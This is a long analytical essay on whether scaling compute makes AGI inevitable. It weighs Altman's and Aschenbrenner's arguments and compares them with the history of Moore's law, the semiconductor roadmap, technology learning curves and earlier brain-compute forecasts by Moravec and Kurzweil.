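# Whether scaling compute makes AGI inevitable, and how the claim compares with Moore's law

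## What the claim says and which parts of it can be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Some AI developers and forecasters expect it to arrive more or less automatically. They argue that more computing power and data keep making AI systems better, so whoever keeps adding them will eventually build AGI, and no single company steers the process. They usually compare this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady interval, about every two years since 1975. Chips kept improving for decades regardless of which manufacturer was ahead, and they argue that AI will do the same.

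### Compute, loss and scaling laws

The claim is mostly about language models, which are programs that contain billions of adjustable numbers. Training means adjusting those numbers until the program does its task well. Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), though the word also covers the calculation needed to run a finished model. The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece, or token, of a huge body of text and code.

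Loss measures how badly a language model predicts text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average, over all positions, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half for the correct token gives a loss of 0.69 at that position, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. Lower is better, but the loss can't reach zero because no one can predict every word of a text.

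A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its compute, size and amount of data. The formula has no term for time, so researchers can use it to calculate the loss that a thousand times more compute would produce, but not when or whether anyone will use that much. Moore's law differs because the time interval is central to it.

Better methods also reach the same ability with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and they multiply it by the physical compute to get "effective compute". A company that uses ten times the compute with methods three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from post-training, the work developers do on a model after pretraining. One result is the reasoning model,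 which learns by trial and reward to work through a problem at length before answering.

### How Altman and Aschenbrenner put the argument

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, summarized the argument in a February 2025 blog post, *Three Observations*, writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Under a logarithmic relationship, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. Going from $1 billion to $10 billion buys the same gain as going from $10 million to $100 million, at a hundred times the price. Steady progress therefore requires spending to grow exponentially.

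Altman argues that investors have reason to keep paying because the social and economic value of a steady rise in intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". If value grew exactly exponentially with intelligence, it would grow as some fixed power of the money spent. If it grows faster than that, then beyond some point each further dollar returns more than the one before, so Altman sees "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future". This conclusion follows from the premise, but Altman offers no data for the premise, and the point where returns per dollar start to rise could lie past what any investor can afford.

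In the second of his three observations, Altman estimated that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, compared with a doubling every 18 months for Moore's law (a popular variant of the two-year figure). Over 18 months, that is a factor of about 32 against a factor of 2. His example was the price per token, which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. These figures measure how much cheaper an existing level of ability becomes, not whether AI will reach the next level. The post also does not call AGI inevitable, and its forecasts are conditional: "if these three observations continue to hold true".

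Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a bolder version of the case, with dates, eight months earlier. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, released the book-sized *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024. Its opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, measures progress in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Training compute had been growing by half an order of magnitude a year (about 3.2-fold), and algorithmic efficiency by about as much. Aschenbrenner expected effective compute, which combines the two, to grow by three to six orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4, up to the end of 2027. His best guess was five, or 100,000-fold. That was roughly the jump from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, which he compared to the jump from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler. He argued that another jump of that size, together with fixes that turn a chatbot into an agent, should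 yield a model able to do an AI researcher's job. He wrote that believing this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, was among those who objected that Aschenbrenner's assumptions needed more scrutiny.

Aschenbrenner's confidence varies. He calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" at the start of the chapter and says "we are on course" for it near the end, in the same passage where he warns of large error bars. He also saw "a very real chance things stall out" for want of training data. In an addendum headed "It's this decade or bust", he reckoned that investment was making compute grow at close to five times the speed of Moore's law, a pace that spending could not sustain. Once a training cluster costs between $100 billion and $1 trillion, he argued, it is near the limit of what companies and economies can afford,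 and from then on budgets can grow only about as fast as GDP. If AGI has not come by then, it may be a long way off. This argument describes a short burst of growth, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a second Moore's law lasting half a century.

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blogger's scorecard of Aschenbrenner's predictions, Dubach (2026) judged that most of the technology and infrastructure predictions it examined had come true or were on track by May 2026, but that most of the political ones, such as a merger of the leading American labs into a state project, had not.

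### Four claims in one

The argument strings together four claims, and good evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for the next.

The loss claim is that loss falls predictably as compute grows. It is the easiest to test because it predicts a number before the experiment. If a large, competently executed training run had a loss well above the curve fitted to smaller runs, that would count against the claim, and several such runs would refute it. No physical law rules out such results. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in late 2024 that scaling laws are "not physical laws" and compared them with Moore's law, an observation that held for a long time. Marcus (2025) quotes the remark with approval in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, having made the same point in 2022.

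The ability claim, that lower loss brings general ability, up to AGI, is far more disputed. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents the dispute as a debate between two invented characters, a sceptic and a believer. The sceptic accepts that loss falls as compute grows but argues that this need not be progress towards general intelligence, since models already beat people at guessing the next token. The believer replies that good guessing requires understanding, because a model cannot predict the next paragraph of a book on evolution without learning something about how evolution works. Evidence against the claim would be a period in which loss kept falling while models remained unable to do some broad class of intellectual work.

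A test of this kind needs a fixed definition of "present methods". Marcus concluded in February 2025 that pure scaling, meaning only more data and more chips, had failed to produce AGI. By then developers were already building reasoning models. No result can refute the ability claim if every new technique counts as scaling. But if new techniques are excluded, the claim is about an approach that the leading companies no longer rely on alone.

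The growth claim is that compute will keep growing. Falling investment in data centres or lasting shortages of chips or electricity would count against it. A shortage of data would, in effect, count against it too, because compute is much less useful without fresh text to train on. Aschenbrenner noted that repeating the same data stops helping after about 16 passes. Funding and electricity supply limit growth much sooner than the laws of physics do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites a calculation that a doubling every 18 months could not last past the year 2250, and sets such physical limits aside as too distant to matter.

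The final part is the no-stopping claim, that nobody can or will halt the process. No curve can test it, because it is about what people do. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts the classic argument, which the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made in 1993: there is so much to gain from superintelligent machines that people will stop at nothing to be first. A halt that governments or companies agreed on and kept to would refute the claim. Past cases in which societies held back a profitable technology would weaken it. The fact that nobody has stopped AI so far is only weak evidence that nobody can.

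### Three meanings of "inevitable"

People who call AGI inevitable can mean that the present method is enough to produce it, that somebody will build it by some method, or that it will arrive on a predictable date.

Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, was making a claim about the method when he wrote in 2022 that "The Game is Over!" and that only scale remained. In 1983 Vinge was sure of the outcome, a "Singularity" beyond which machine intelligence transforms human life, but he thought the technical route to it was unpredictable and unimportant. The inventor Ray Kurzweil adds a date, the mid-2040s, which he gets by extending exponential trends. A prediction with a date can be proved wrong. Fisher and Severini cite the historian Henry Adams, who started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted in 1909 that technological progress would become "a straight line to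 infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

AGI could still arrive even if scaling compute proves insufficient. Whether scaling is enough remains an open question in the industry. In *What comes after AGI?* (2026), Tim Genewein, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, treats bigger models as only one of four routes beyond AGI. According to a Russian news report on the essay, *Что будет после AGI* (2026), Genewein says researchers disagree about whether existing designs can overcome their weaknesses in continual learning and decision-making or must be replaced.

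"Inevitable" is much stronger than "likely" in any of the three meanings. Fisher and Severini contrast Vinge with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named two conditions for a future transformed by superintelligence: that present trends in technology continue, and that superintelligence is feasible at all. Bostrom thought each condition was probable but not guaranteed. After arguing both sides, Patel gave a 70% probability that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together produce AGI by 2040, and a 30% probability that the sceptic was right.

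If each of the four claims has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. To be 90% sure of all four, one would have to be more than 97% sure of each.

The four claims are not independent. More capable models attract investors, which makes the growth claim more likely to hold, but they also frighten people, which makes a halt more likely and the no-stopping claim less likely to hold. The joint probability is therefore the chance that loss keeps falling, times the chance that ability follows *given* that it does, and so on for the remaining claims. If each claim has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is at least 60% (if their failures never coincide) and at most 90% (if they always do). These figures apply only to the scaling argument, since AGI might still arrive through a discovery that needed little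 extra compute.

### Two meanings of "no single driver"

The comparison with Moore's law is ambiguous in another way. "No single driver" can mean that nobody controls the process, or that the process could continue if any one participant left. If five interchangeable companies all obey one regulator, the regulator controls the process even though each company is replaceable. A process that nobody controls can still depend on the one firm that makes an essential part.

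Altman's post leans towards the view that individual AI companies are replaceable. He wrote that AI may turn out like the transistor, a discovery that spread through the whole economy until hardly anyone thought about transistor companies. *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* (2025) similarly argues against the common picture of one company and a handful of decision-makers creating AGI. We can test this by asking how soon the runner-up would have done what the leader did.

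*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a critique of how technology executives write about AGI, is about steering. Its example is a 2024 passage in which Altman describes the history of AI as humanity learning to "melt sand" and ending up with thinking machines. This description makes a long series of decisions by particular firms look like a natural process that works "the way gravity works". The critique is fair but limited, since a self-serving story can also be true. Showing that somebody steers AI development requires finding a decision that changed the pace or direction of the whole field.

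### Whether AGI is too vague to be inevitable

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender (2025) reject the question in *The Myth of AGI*. They argue that AGI has no precise meaning, and that the executives and investors who present it as inevitable use the word to raise money and avoid accountability. The definitions they list include the one in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and one in a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, based on a system's capacity to generate $100 billion in profit. If there is no agreed definition, a company can announce that AGI has arrived whenever it suits them.

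They have a point, and people inside the field concede much of it. Altman himself calls AGI "a weakly defined term". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, complains that some people use it for a current model with tools and others for an AI that could run civilisation without humans. In 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, told investors that "for many tasks" AGI had already been achieved and that such milestones were "kind of senseless", according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter*. Forecasts also differ by decades depending on the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation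 of labour.

The usual reply is to replace the word "AGI" with a test. Aschenbrenner's test is adequate for this purpose. It defines AGI as a system that can automate basically all the jobs a person could do remotely. "Most remote work" is a slightly milder version. Both can be checked against actual jobs, and an executive cannot declare either one passed just because a model did well in an exam. Both clearly exclude physical work, which is a real omission. They also separate what a system *can* do from what employers have let it do, and that difference accounts for part of the gap between 2047 and 2116.

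If "inevitable" refers to the automation of most remote work, the claim can turn out false, and Hanna and Bender's objection to it is much weaker. A concrete test doesn't make people agree, though. Sarma and colleagues found that substantial disagreement remains among people who share definitions and information, even when they have similar training and work in the same organisation, so vagueness can't be the only cause.

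## Moore's law: how the doubling was kept up, and by whom

The comparison with Moore's law is easier to check than any claim about AGI, because chips have a sixty-year record. That record begins in 1965, when the trade magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, the director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the next ten years of his industry. Integrated circuits, which combine many components on one piece of silicon, still cost more than the same circuits wired by hand, and NASA and the US military were almost the only buyers. In his forecast, Moore wanted to convince readers that integrated circuits would become the cheaper option.

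### A forecast from five points

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, based his forecast on the cost per component. Putting more components on a chip lowers the cost of each, because they share the cost of the silicon and the package. Beyond some number, defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. The number that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore saw no reason for that rate to change for at least ten years, so he projected 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

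The forecast is that the number of components after t years will be N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T), where N₀ is the starting number and T is the doubling time in years. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015), the lithography specialist Chris Mack starts from a chip with about 64 components that Fairchild was about to release. After ten years, N is 64 × 2¹⁰ = 65,536 if T = 1, but only 64 × 2⁵ = 2,048 if T = 2.

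Moore based his forecast on five data points, the first of which was a single transistor from 1959, but it still came close. By 1975 Intel, which Moore had co-founded in 1968, was preparing a memory chip with some 32,000 components, one doubling short of the prediction.

Moore lengthened the doubling time in 1975. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) split the growth in components per chip since 1959, about 65,000-fold, into its causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines had made them about 32 times denser, which together gives a factor of 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called cleverness, meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface, but Intel's newest memory chips had almost no waste left to remove. Larger chips and finer lines accounted for a little over nine of the sixteen doublings, which on their own would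 be one doubling about every 1.7 years. Moore rounded this to two years and expected the slower pace to set in by the end of the decade.

Moore correctly predicted the pace to which doubling would slow, but the slowdown came earlier than he expected. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalled that the new memory chips were a disaster because radiation from their own packaging wiped out stored bits. Without those chips, the slowdown began immediately.

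In *Establishing Moore's Law*, Mollick (2006) argues that the law looks accurate because people kept revising it. It started as a rule about the cheapest chip and became one about the densest memory chips, and writers have quoted doubling times of one year, 18 months and two years. Over fifty years, doubling every two years multiplies the number of components on a chip by about 33 million, while doubling every 18 months multiplies it by about 11 billion. The criticism applies best to the law's first two decades. By Mack's account, processors have still managed an extraordinary record of doubling roughly every two years since the early 1970s.

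### Why smaller transistors were better, and when that ended

A transistor is an electrical switch, and for about thirty years a smaller one was better in nearly every way. Robert Dennard of IBM formulated the rule for shrinking transistors in 1974. If engineers divide every dimension of a transistor, and the voltage that drives it, by 1.4, it takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on a chip. Each transistor switches about 1.4 times as fast, because the current has less far to travel. Each also uses half the power, because voltage and current both fall by a factor of 1.4, so a chip with twice as many transistors gives off no more heat than the old one.

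Shrinking also made transistors cheaper, as long as the price of a given area of finished silicon did not rise. Moore said that price had stayed at about a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had been in the business. Manufacturers had to work hard to keep it there. Mack reports that the share of usable chips rose from about 20% in the 1970s to 80–90%, and that manufacturers moved to larger wafers, the silicon discs from which they cut chips. Lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns with light, became 100 times as expensive over 35 years but also 100 times as fast. The price of one transistor fell from $30 to about a billionth of a dollar.

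These benefits ended at different times. In the early 2000s, as transistors shrank below 100 nanometres, current began to leak through them even when they were off. Engineers could not keep cutting the voltage, so a smaller transistor was no longer both faster and more efficient. Clock speeds, the rate at which a chip steps through its operations, have been flat since 2004, according to Asterisk's article *How Hardware Affects AI Progress* (about 2023).

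It is harder to say when transistor prices stopped falling. Asterisk puts it in 2011. Mack, writing in 2015, thought prices were still falling by roughly 17% a year, because silicon was getting about 10% more expensive per unit of area each year while each transistor needed about 25% less of it. He suspected that the decline would soon end. The number of transistors on the largest chips kept rising. Anyone who says that AI will follow Moore's law therefore has to specify whether they mean the trend in transistor count, speed or price.

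### How the industry roadmap worked

No chip maker can shrink a transistor alone. The light source, the light-sensitive coating, the etching chemicals and the measuring instruments come from different firms, and changing one step forces changes to the steps before and after it. Planning has to start long before the new chip exists. The historian Cyrus Mody writes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* (2015) that Fairchild and Intel had cut back their own long-range research, and that other chip makers followed them and left this work to suppliers, universities and governments. Much of the innovation therefore came from organisations that could not see each other's plans. Before 1992, each supplier gathered its customers' wishes and drew up its own plan, according to 3D InCites' *RIP ITRS v1.0* (2015).

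*International Technology Roadmaps*, a 1995 account by Spencer and Seidel from inside the industry, describes what replaced this. The first roadmaps came out of workshops in 1987 and 1988 that planned the work of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers and the US government. In April 1991 the government helped convene nearly 100 people to ask whether American firms could get about one generation ahead of forecasts and make a one-gigabit static memory chip by 2000. The group generally thought they could, but companies doubted that hurrying would be profitable. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, then took over the work and put Moore in charge. The association's own roadmap scheduled the same chip for 2004.

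The association's planners began with a table that described a leading chip at three-year intervals up to 2007. They got the feature sizes and the complexity by extending historical trends. Three of its rows show the idea:

| | 1992 | 1995 | 1998 | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest feature (micrometres) | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Bits on a DRAM memory chip | 16 million | 64 million | 256 million | 1 billion | 4 billion | 16 billion |
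| Wafer processing cost per cm² | $4.00 | $3.90 | $3.80 | $3.70 | $3.60 | $3.50 |

Eleven working groups, on subjects such as lithography, wiring, materials and packaging, started from this table. Each worked out what its technology would need to meet the dates, and circulated a draft. In November 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government met for three days in Irving, Texas, to fit the drafts together. The lithography group, for example, had to talk to the wiring and materials groups because its choices affected theirs. Sessions alternated until the groups agreed, and they took what they couldn't settle to an open debate.

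The groups also budgeted the processing cost, allowing 35% for lithography and 25% for metal wiring and etching. The association then made the results free to anyone in the world. A coatings company could look up what its product would have to do and by what year, and could expect the makers of the printing machines to aim for the same date.

The roadmap was not binding, but companies used it to set priorities, and the US government used it to help decide which chip research to fund. The roadmapping process cost about $1 million a year. Organisations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1997, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS*, and full revisions of the international roadmap came out in odd-numbered years until 2013.

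The planners of the 1994 edition assumed that complexity would go on quadrupling every three years for another 15 years. Many experts objected that this was exceedingly difficult, but Spencer and Seidel report that nobody could agree on how much slower to go, so the planners kept Moore's law.

### A prophecy that its believers fulfilled

Moore came to see his law as a cause of progress as well as a description of it. Once companies recognised that a new generation of technology arrived every three years, they started aiming for one every two years to get ahead of their competitors. "We changed the slope", Moore wrote. The 1994 roadmap had scheduled 0.10-micrometre features for 2007, but Moore reported that a 0.09-micrometre process was already entering production.

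He also explained why companies had to keep pace. Chip makers in effect sell real estate, at that billion dollars an acre. A firm that stays a generation behind fits fewer transistors on each acre, so its products cost more and perform worse, which Moore called "competitively catastrophic". Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, quotes a blunter account from Andrew Odlyzko of Bell Labs in his 2009 essay on The Technium, *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* Odlyzko said managers told a thousand researchers to double the performance of the company's processors in 18 months or lose their jobs, rather than asking them to leapfrog the competition.

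Carver Mead, the Caltech engineer who popularised the name "Moore's law", puts more weight on belief. He told Courtland in *Q&A* that people make an enormous effort only if they expect it to succeed, and that this effort makes the prediction come true. But belief would have achieved little if transistors had been physically unable to shrink so far. Around 1970, Mead and his student Bruce Hoeneisen calculated that they would still work at 150 nanometres, about a hundredth of the size anyone had thought possible. Belief has also failed to make several predictions come true. Moore expected the industry's next wafers to be 450 millimetres across, but manufacturers never adopted them. Lithography with extreme-ultraviolet light was supposed to be ready as early as 2004 but reached mass production only around 2019.

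The historian David Brock compares Moore's law to an act of Congress. On this view, which Mody reports, the industry's leading institutions "legislated" the doubling because a common target helped them coordinate. Brock wrote that Moore's law "has not and will not happen of its own accord". Mody agrees that people made the law but thinks few of them ever felt that they had. Even the heads of chip companies were largely locked in to the doubling, because they believed their partners and rivals were. He likens Moore's law to the law of supply and demand, which also arises from people's actions yet constrains each of them.

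This matters for AI because the head of an AI company can truthfully say that slowing down alone would be pointless while still helping to keep the race going. The companies might not find it easy to slow down together, either. The chip industry's roadmap worked without enforcement because each firm gained by meeting its dates. Firms that could profit from beating a three-year schedule would have had even more reason to beat a slower one, so a deliberate slowdown would have needed enforcement.

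### More researchers and fewer manufacturers

Keeping the doubling steady has taken a steep rise in effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that each doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The 2017 working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* adds up the research budgets of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers and divides the total by the average pay of highly educated workers. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired, not a headcount. A two-year doubling time is a constant growth rate of about 35% a year, and the paper's model treats that rate as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. If the growth rate stays the same while the number of researchers rises 18-fold, productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18,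 or 6.8% a year. That factor depends on which budgets are counted, and ranges from 8 on the paper's narrowest industry-wide measure to 26 on its broadest.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder" in the paper's title. After 25 doublings, a chip is more than 30 million times as dense as it was, and doubling it again adds far more than the first doubling did, so it is no surprise that the work takes more people. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't change the finding that the industry kept its pace only by doubling its research effort about every ten years.

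Chipmakers paid for the doubling out of their sales. By Moore's count, the industry's revenue grew a hundredfold between Intel's founding in 1968 and the middle of the 2000s, but he warned that capital costs had begun to rise faster than revenue. Chip factories have become exponentially more expensive, a trend the industry calls Rock's law, and a leading-edge factory now costs more than $20 billion. Few companies can afford one, and the number able to make the most advanced chips fell from roughly two dozen in the early 2000s to three by the early 2020s: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States.

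All three depend on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print their finest patterns. The phrase "no single driver" therefore fits the early industry much better than the present one, at least in the sense that no participant was indispensable. Texas Instruments and others would have carried on if Fairchild had closed in 1965, but the leading manufacturers would have no other supplier of these machines if ASML closed today. This dependence also lets governments control access to the machines. From 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld the licence that ASML needed to ship them to China.

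### Kelly's case that the curve comes from the technology

Mack concludes that nothing about Moore's law was inevitable. Kelly thinks that nearly everything about it was, except the speed.

His best argument that the trends were not self-fulfilling prophecies is that they began before anyone knew about them. Hard disks started to improve exponentially in 1956, almost a decade before Moore's article and about fifty years before anyone named a law after the trend. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published his curves for the cost of reading DNA, reviewers replied that they knew of no evidence for an exponential fall. Ray Kurzweil estimated how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy from 1900 onward, and found exponential growth through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits.

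Kelly also argues that belief is not enough to sustain the doubling. Investors would have been delighted to see solar panels double in efficiency and halve in cost every two years, but in 2009 he could find no such trend, although most solar panels are made of silicon too. Even within computing, the power of processors doubled every 21 months and the density of memory chips every 16, under the same managers and financial system. He concludes that the differences must come from the technologies, and argues that the fast-improving ones all get better as they get smaller. Bits and transistors have much more room to improve than skyscrapers and aeroplanes, which run into limits on energy. In his view, any civilisation that discovers microelectronics will get some version of Moore's law, and its economy will affect only the pace. He thinks even a Soviet-style world would have managed it, though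 more slowly.

The timing shows that the roadmap did not create the trend, since chips had been doubling for more than thirty years before the meeting in Texas. It doesn't show that the trend came from the material, because companies were investing in better chips and disks long before anyone drew a graph. Kelly also looked specifically for examples of exponential progress, and he acknowledges that most technical progress is neither exponential nor steady, so we can't use his collection of successes to estimate how often a promising curve stops. Moore gave an example from his own industry. In 1975 he noted that wafers were growing about as fast as chips. A colleague later worked out that the trend implied wafers 57 inches across by 2000, but actual wafers reached about 12 inches.

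Kelly accepts that every such curve eventually flattens, but he argues that another technology then takes over, so that Moore's law, suitably redefined, "will never end". However, if the definition can change from transistors per chip to transistors per dollar, and then to whatever improves next, no result could count against the law. The ability claim about AI has the same weakness when every new technique counts as scaling.

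### Disks, telephone lines, aircraft and solar panels

Kelly's own history of hard disks suggests that their density grew at a steady rate for 35 years at least partly because IBM found that rate profitable, although he uses them as an example of a curve that nobody steered. He reports that IBM, which held the patents, set the pace from 1956 to 1991 at about 25% more density a year, which kept its profit margins comfortable. In the 1980s, competitors began to make smaller disks that improved faster, and in 1990 IBM ordered its engineers to aim for 60% a year, a rate that increases density about 110-fold in a decade, compared with about ninefold at 25%. By the late 1990s the annual rate had passed 100%.

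American telecommunications changed even more abruptly. Larry Roberts, one of the designers of the early internet, told Kelly that the cost of sending data halved every 79 months before deregulation and every 12 months afterwards. Over ten years, the first rate cuts the cost about threefold and the second about a thousandfold. The law can't explain the whole change. Kelly dates deregulation to 1993, but Congress didn't pass the Telecommunications Act until 1996, and optical fibre that carries many colours of light at once was spreading in the same period. Still, money and competition clearly mattered. If a decision can make that much difference in ten years, then people who choose "only" the slope are still choosing most of what they care about.

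Likewise, the claim that AGI will arrive eventually, at a speed that depends on investment and law, doesn't support any particular date. It could be true whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2128, and a century's delay would matter a great deal to the people living through it.

Kelly's essay opens with the example of aircraft speed. In 1953 the US Air Force plotted the speeds of the fastest flying machines since the Wright brothers, from 6.8 km/h in 1903 to 1,215 km/h in 1953. The curve implied that something could reach orbital speed within four years. Hardly anyone believed it, but in 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The forecast came true only because rockets replaced aeroplanes and two rival governments were willing to pay for them. Aeroplanes themselves stopped getting faster, and the speed record for a crewed jet, about 3,530 km/h, dates from 1976. The example also fits poorly with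 Kelly's own theory, since flying faster is the kind of progress that takes more and more energy.

In 2009 he used solar panels and lithium-ion batteries to show that a technology could have eager investors and no exponential trend. Over the next decade, the price of solar panels fell by roughly nine-tenths, and battery prices fell by a similar amount. That removes two of his main examples of belief not being enough, but it supports his broader view that exponential improvement is common. Governments, most notably in Germany and China, also had a large part in these declines, because their subsidies created demand for the factories' output.

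### How well such trends forecast

The solar story fits the learning curve, an older rule that costs fall as manufacturers gain experience, better than it fits Moore's law. *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* (van Gerven, 2023) presents the case for the learning curve made by Walden Rhines, the former head of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics. Rhines plotted the cost of an electronic switch against the total number ever made, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and got a straight line on logarithmic scales, which means that the cost falls by the same percentage each time the total doubles. He sees this as close to a law of nature and expects it to outlast the transistor.

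The learning curve is C = a × Q^(−b), where C is the cost of one unit, Q is the number made so far, and a and b are constants. Like a scaling law for language models, it does not include time. Suppose each doubling of Q cuts the cost by 20%. If Q doubles every two years, the cost falls by 20% every two years, and a graph of cost against time will look like Moore's law. If buyers lose interest and Q takes ten years to double, the same 20% fall takes ten years. On Rhines's own theory, then, the fall depends on people continuing to buy, although he calls it inevitable.

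Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested both rules in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They collected costs and production figures for 62 technologies, fitted six formulas to the earlier years of each series and checked how well each predicted the later years. The learning curve did best, closely followed by a generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall by a steady percentage each year. The two are hard to tell apart because production also tended to grow exponentially.

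*How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) measures how wrong such forecasts usually are. It treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which falls by an average amount each year, plus or minus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so the range of likely outcomes widens with every year of the forecast. On past data for 53 technologies, the errors were about as large as the model implied. Extending a trend is therefore a reasonable method, but it produces a range of outcomes with probabilities attached, so it cannot show that any one of them is inevitable. The method would probably do worse on a new technology picked at random, because long data series exist mainly for technologies that succeeded.

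People who predict the end of a trend also have a poor record. Kelly notes that IBM scientists said in 1978 that Moore's law had ten years left, and said the same in 1988. Moore expected it to end at 250 nanometres, which the industry passed in 1997.

### Chip scaling in 2025 and 2026

Transistors are still shrinking, but slowly. TSMC began mass production of its "2-nanometre" generation at the end of 2025, though the name no longer matches the size of anything on the chip. By TSMC's figures, the new process fits about 15% more transistors into the same area than the version of the previous generation that entered production two years earlier. Under Moore's law, the number would have doubled. The new process also uses 25% to 30% less power at the same speed.

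The number of transistors per product has grown faster than that because designers now join several pieces of silicon together. Nvidia's 2022 H100 processor had 80 billion transistors on one piece, and its 2024 successor, Blackwell, had 208 billion on two. That is 2.6 times as many per product, more than the doubling Moore's law predicts over two years, but only 1.3 times as many per piece.

Transistors are also no longer the only thing that limits a computer. Asterisk reports that the peak speed of processors grew 90,000-fold in twenty years, while the speed at which they can fetch data from memory grew only 30-fold. Paolo Gargini, who chaired the body that succeeded the international roadmap, expected lithography to reach its limits around 2029. Stacking transistors in layers could raise the count further. But a product with twice as much silicon costs more to make and needs more power,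 so this kind of growth depends on how much buyers will spend, unlike growth from shrinking transistors in its best years.

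## Scaling laws for language models, and the older argument from computing power

Decades before today's language models, some researchers used Moore's law to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. They estimated how much computation a human brain does, then extrapolated the falling price of computing to find the year when a machine that powerful would become affordable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* traces the method to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1970 used an estimate of the number of neurons in the brain, assumed that components would keep shrinking, and expected an intelligent machine in 1993, give or take ten years.

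### Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked the method out in more detail in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). He started from the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

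Moravec checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction. Moravec then assumed that human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, and he expected them to reach that price in the 2020s.

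He listed his earlier estimates in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). Ray Kurzweil, who forecast a "Singularity" in the mid-2040s, estimated a higher figure.

| Forecast | Operations per second to match a brain | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
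| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | A $1,000 computer | About 2023 |

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold in 24 years. Part of the increase came from his choice to scale up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. His predicted date for human-level AI barely moved after the 1980s because computing was getting cheaper faster than he had expected. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, rejected the whole approach. He thought the computers of the 1970s were already powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical advances equivalent to the work of two Newtons and three Einsteins.

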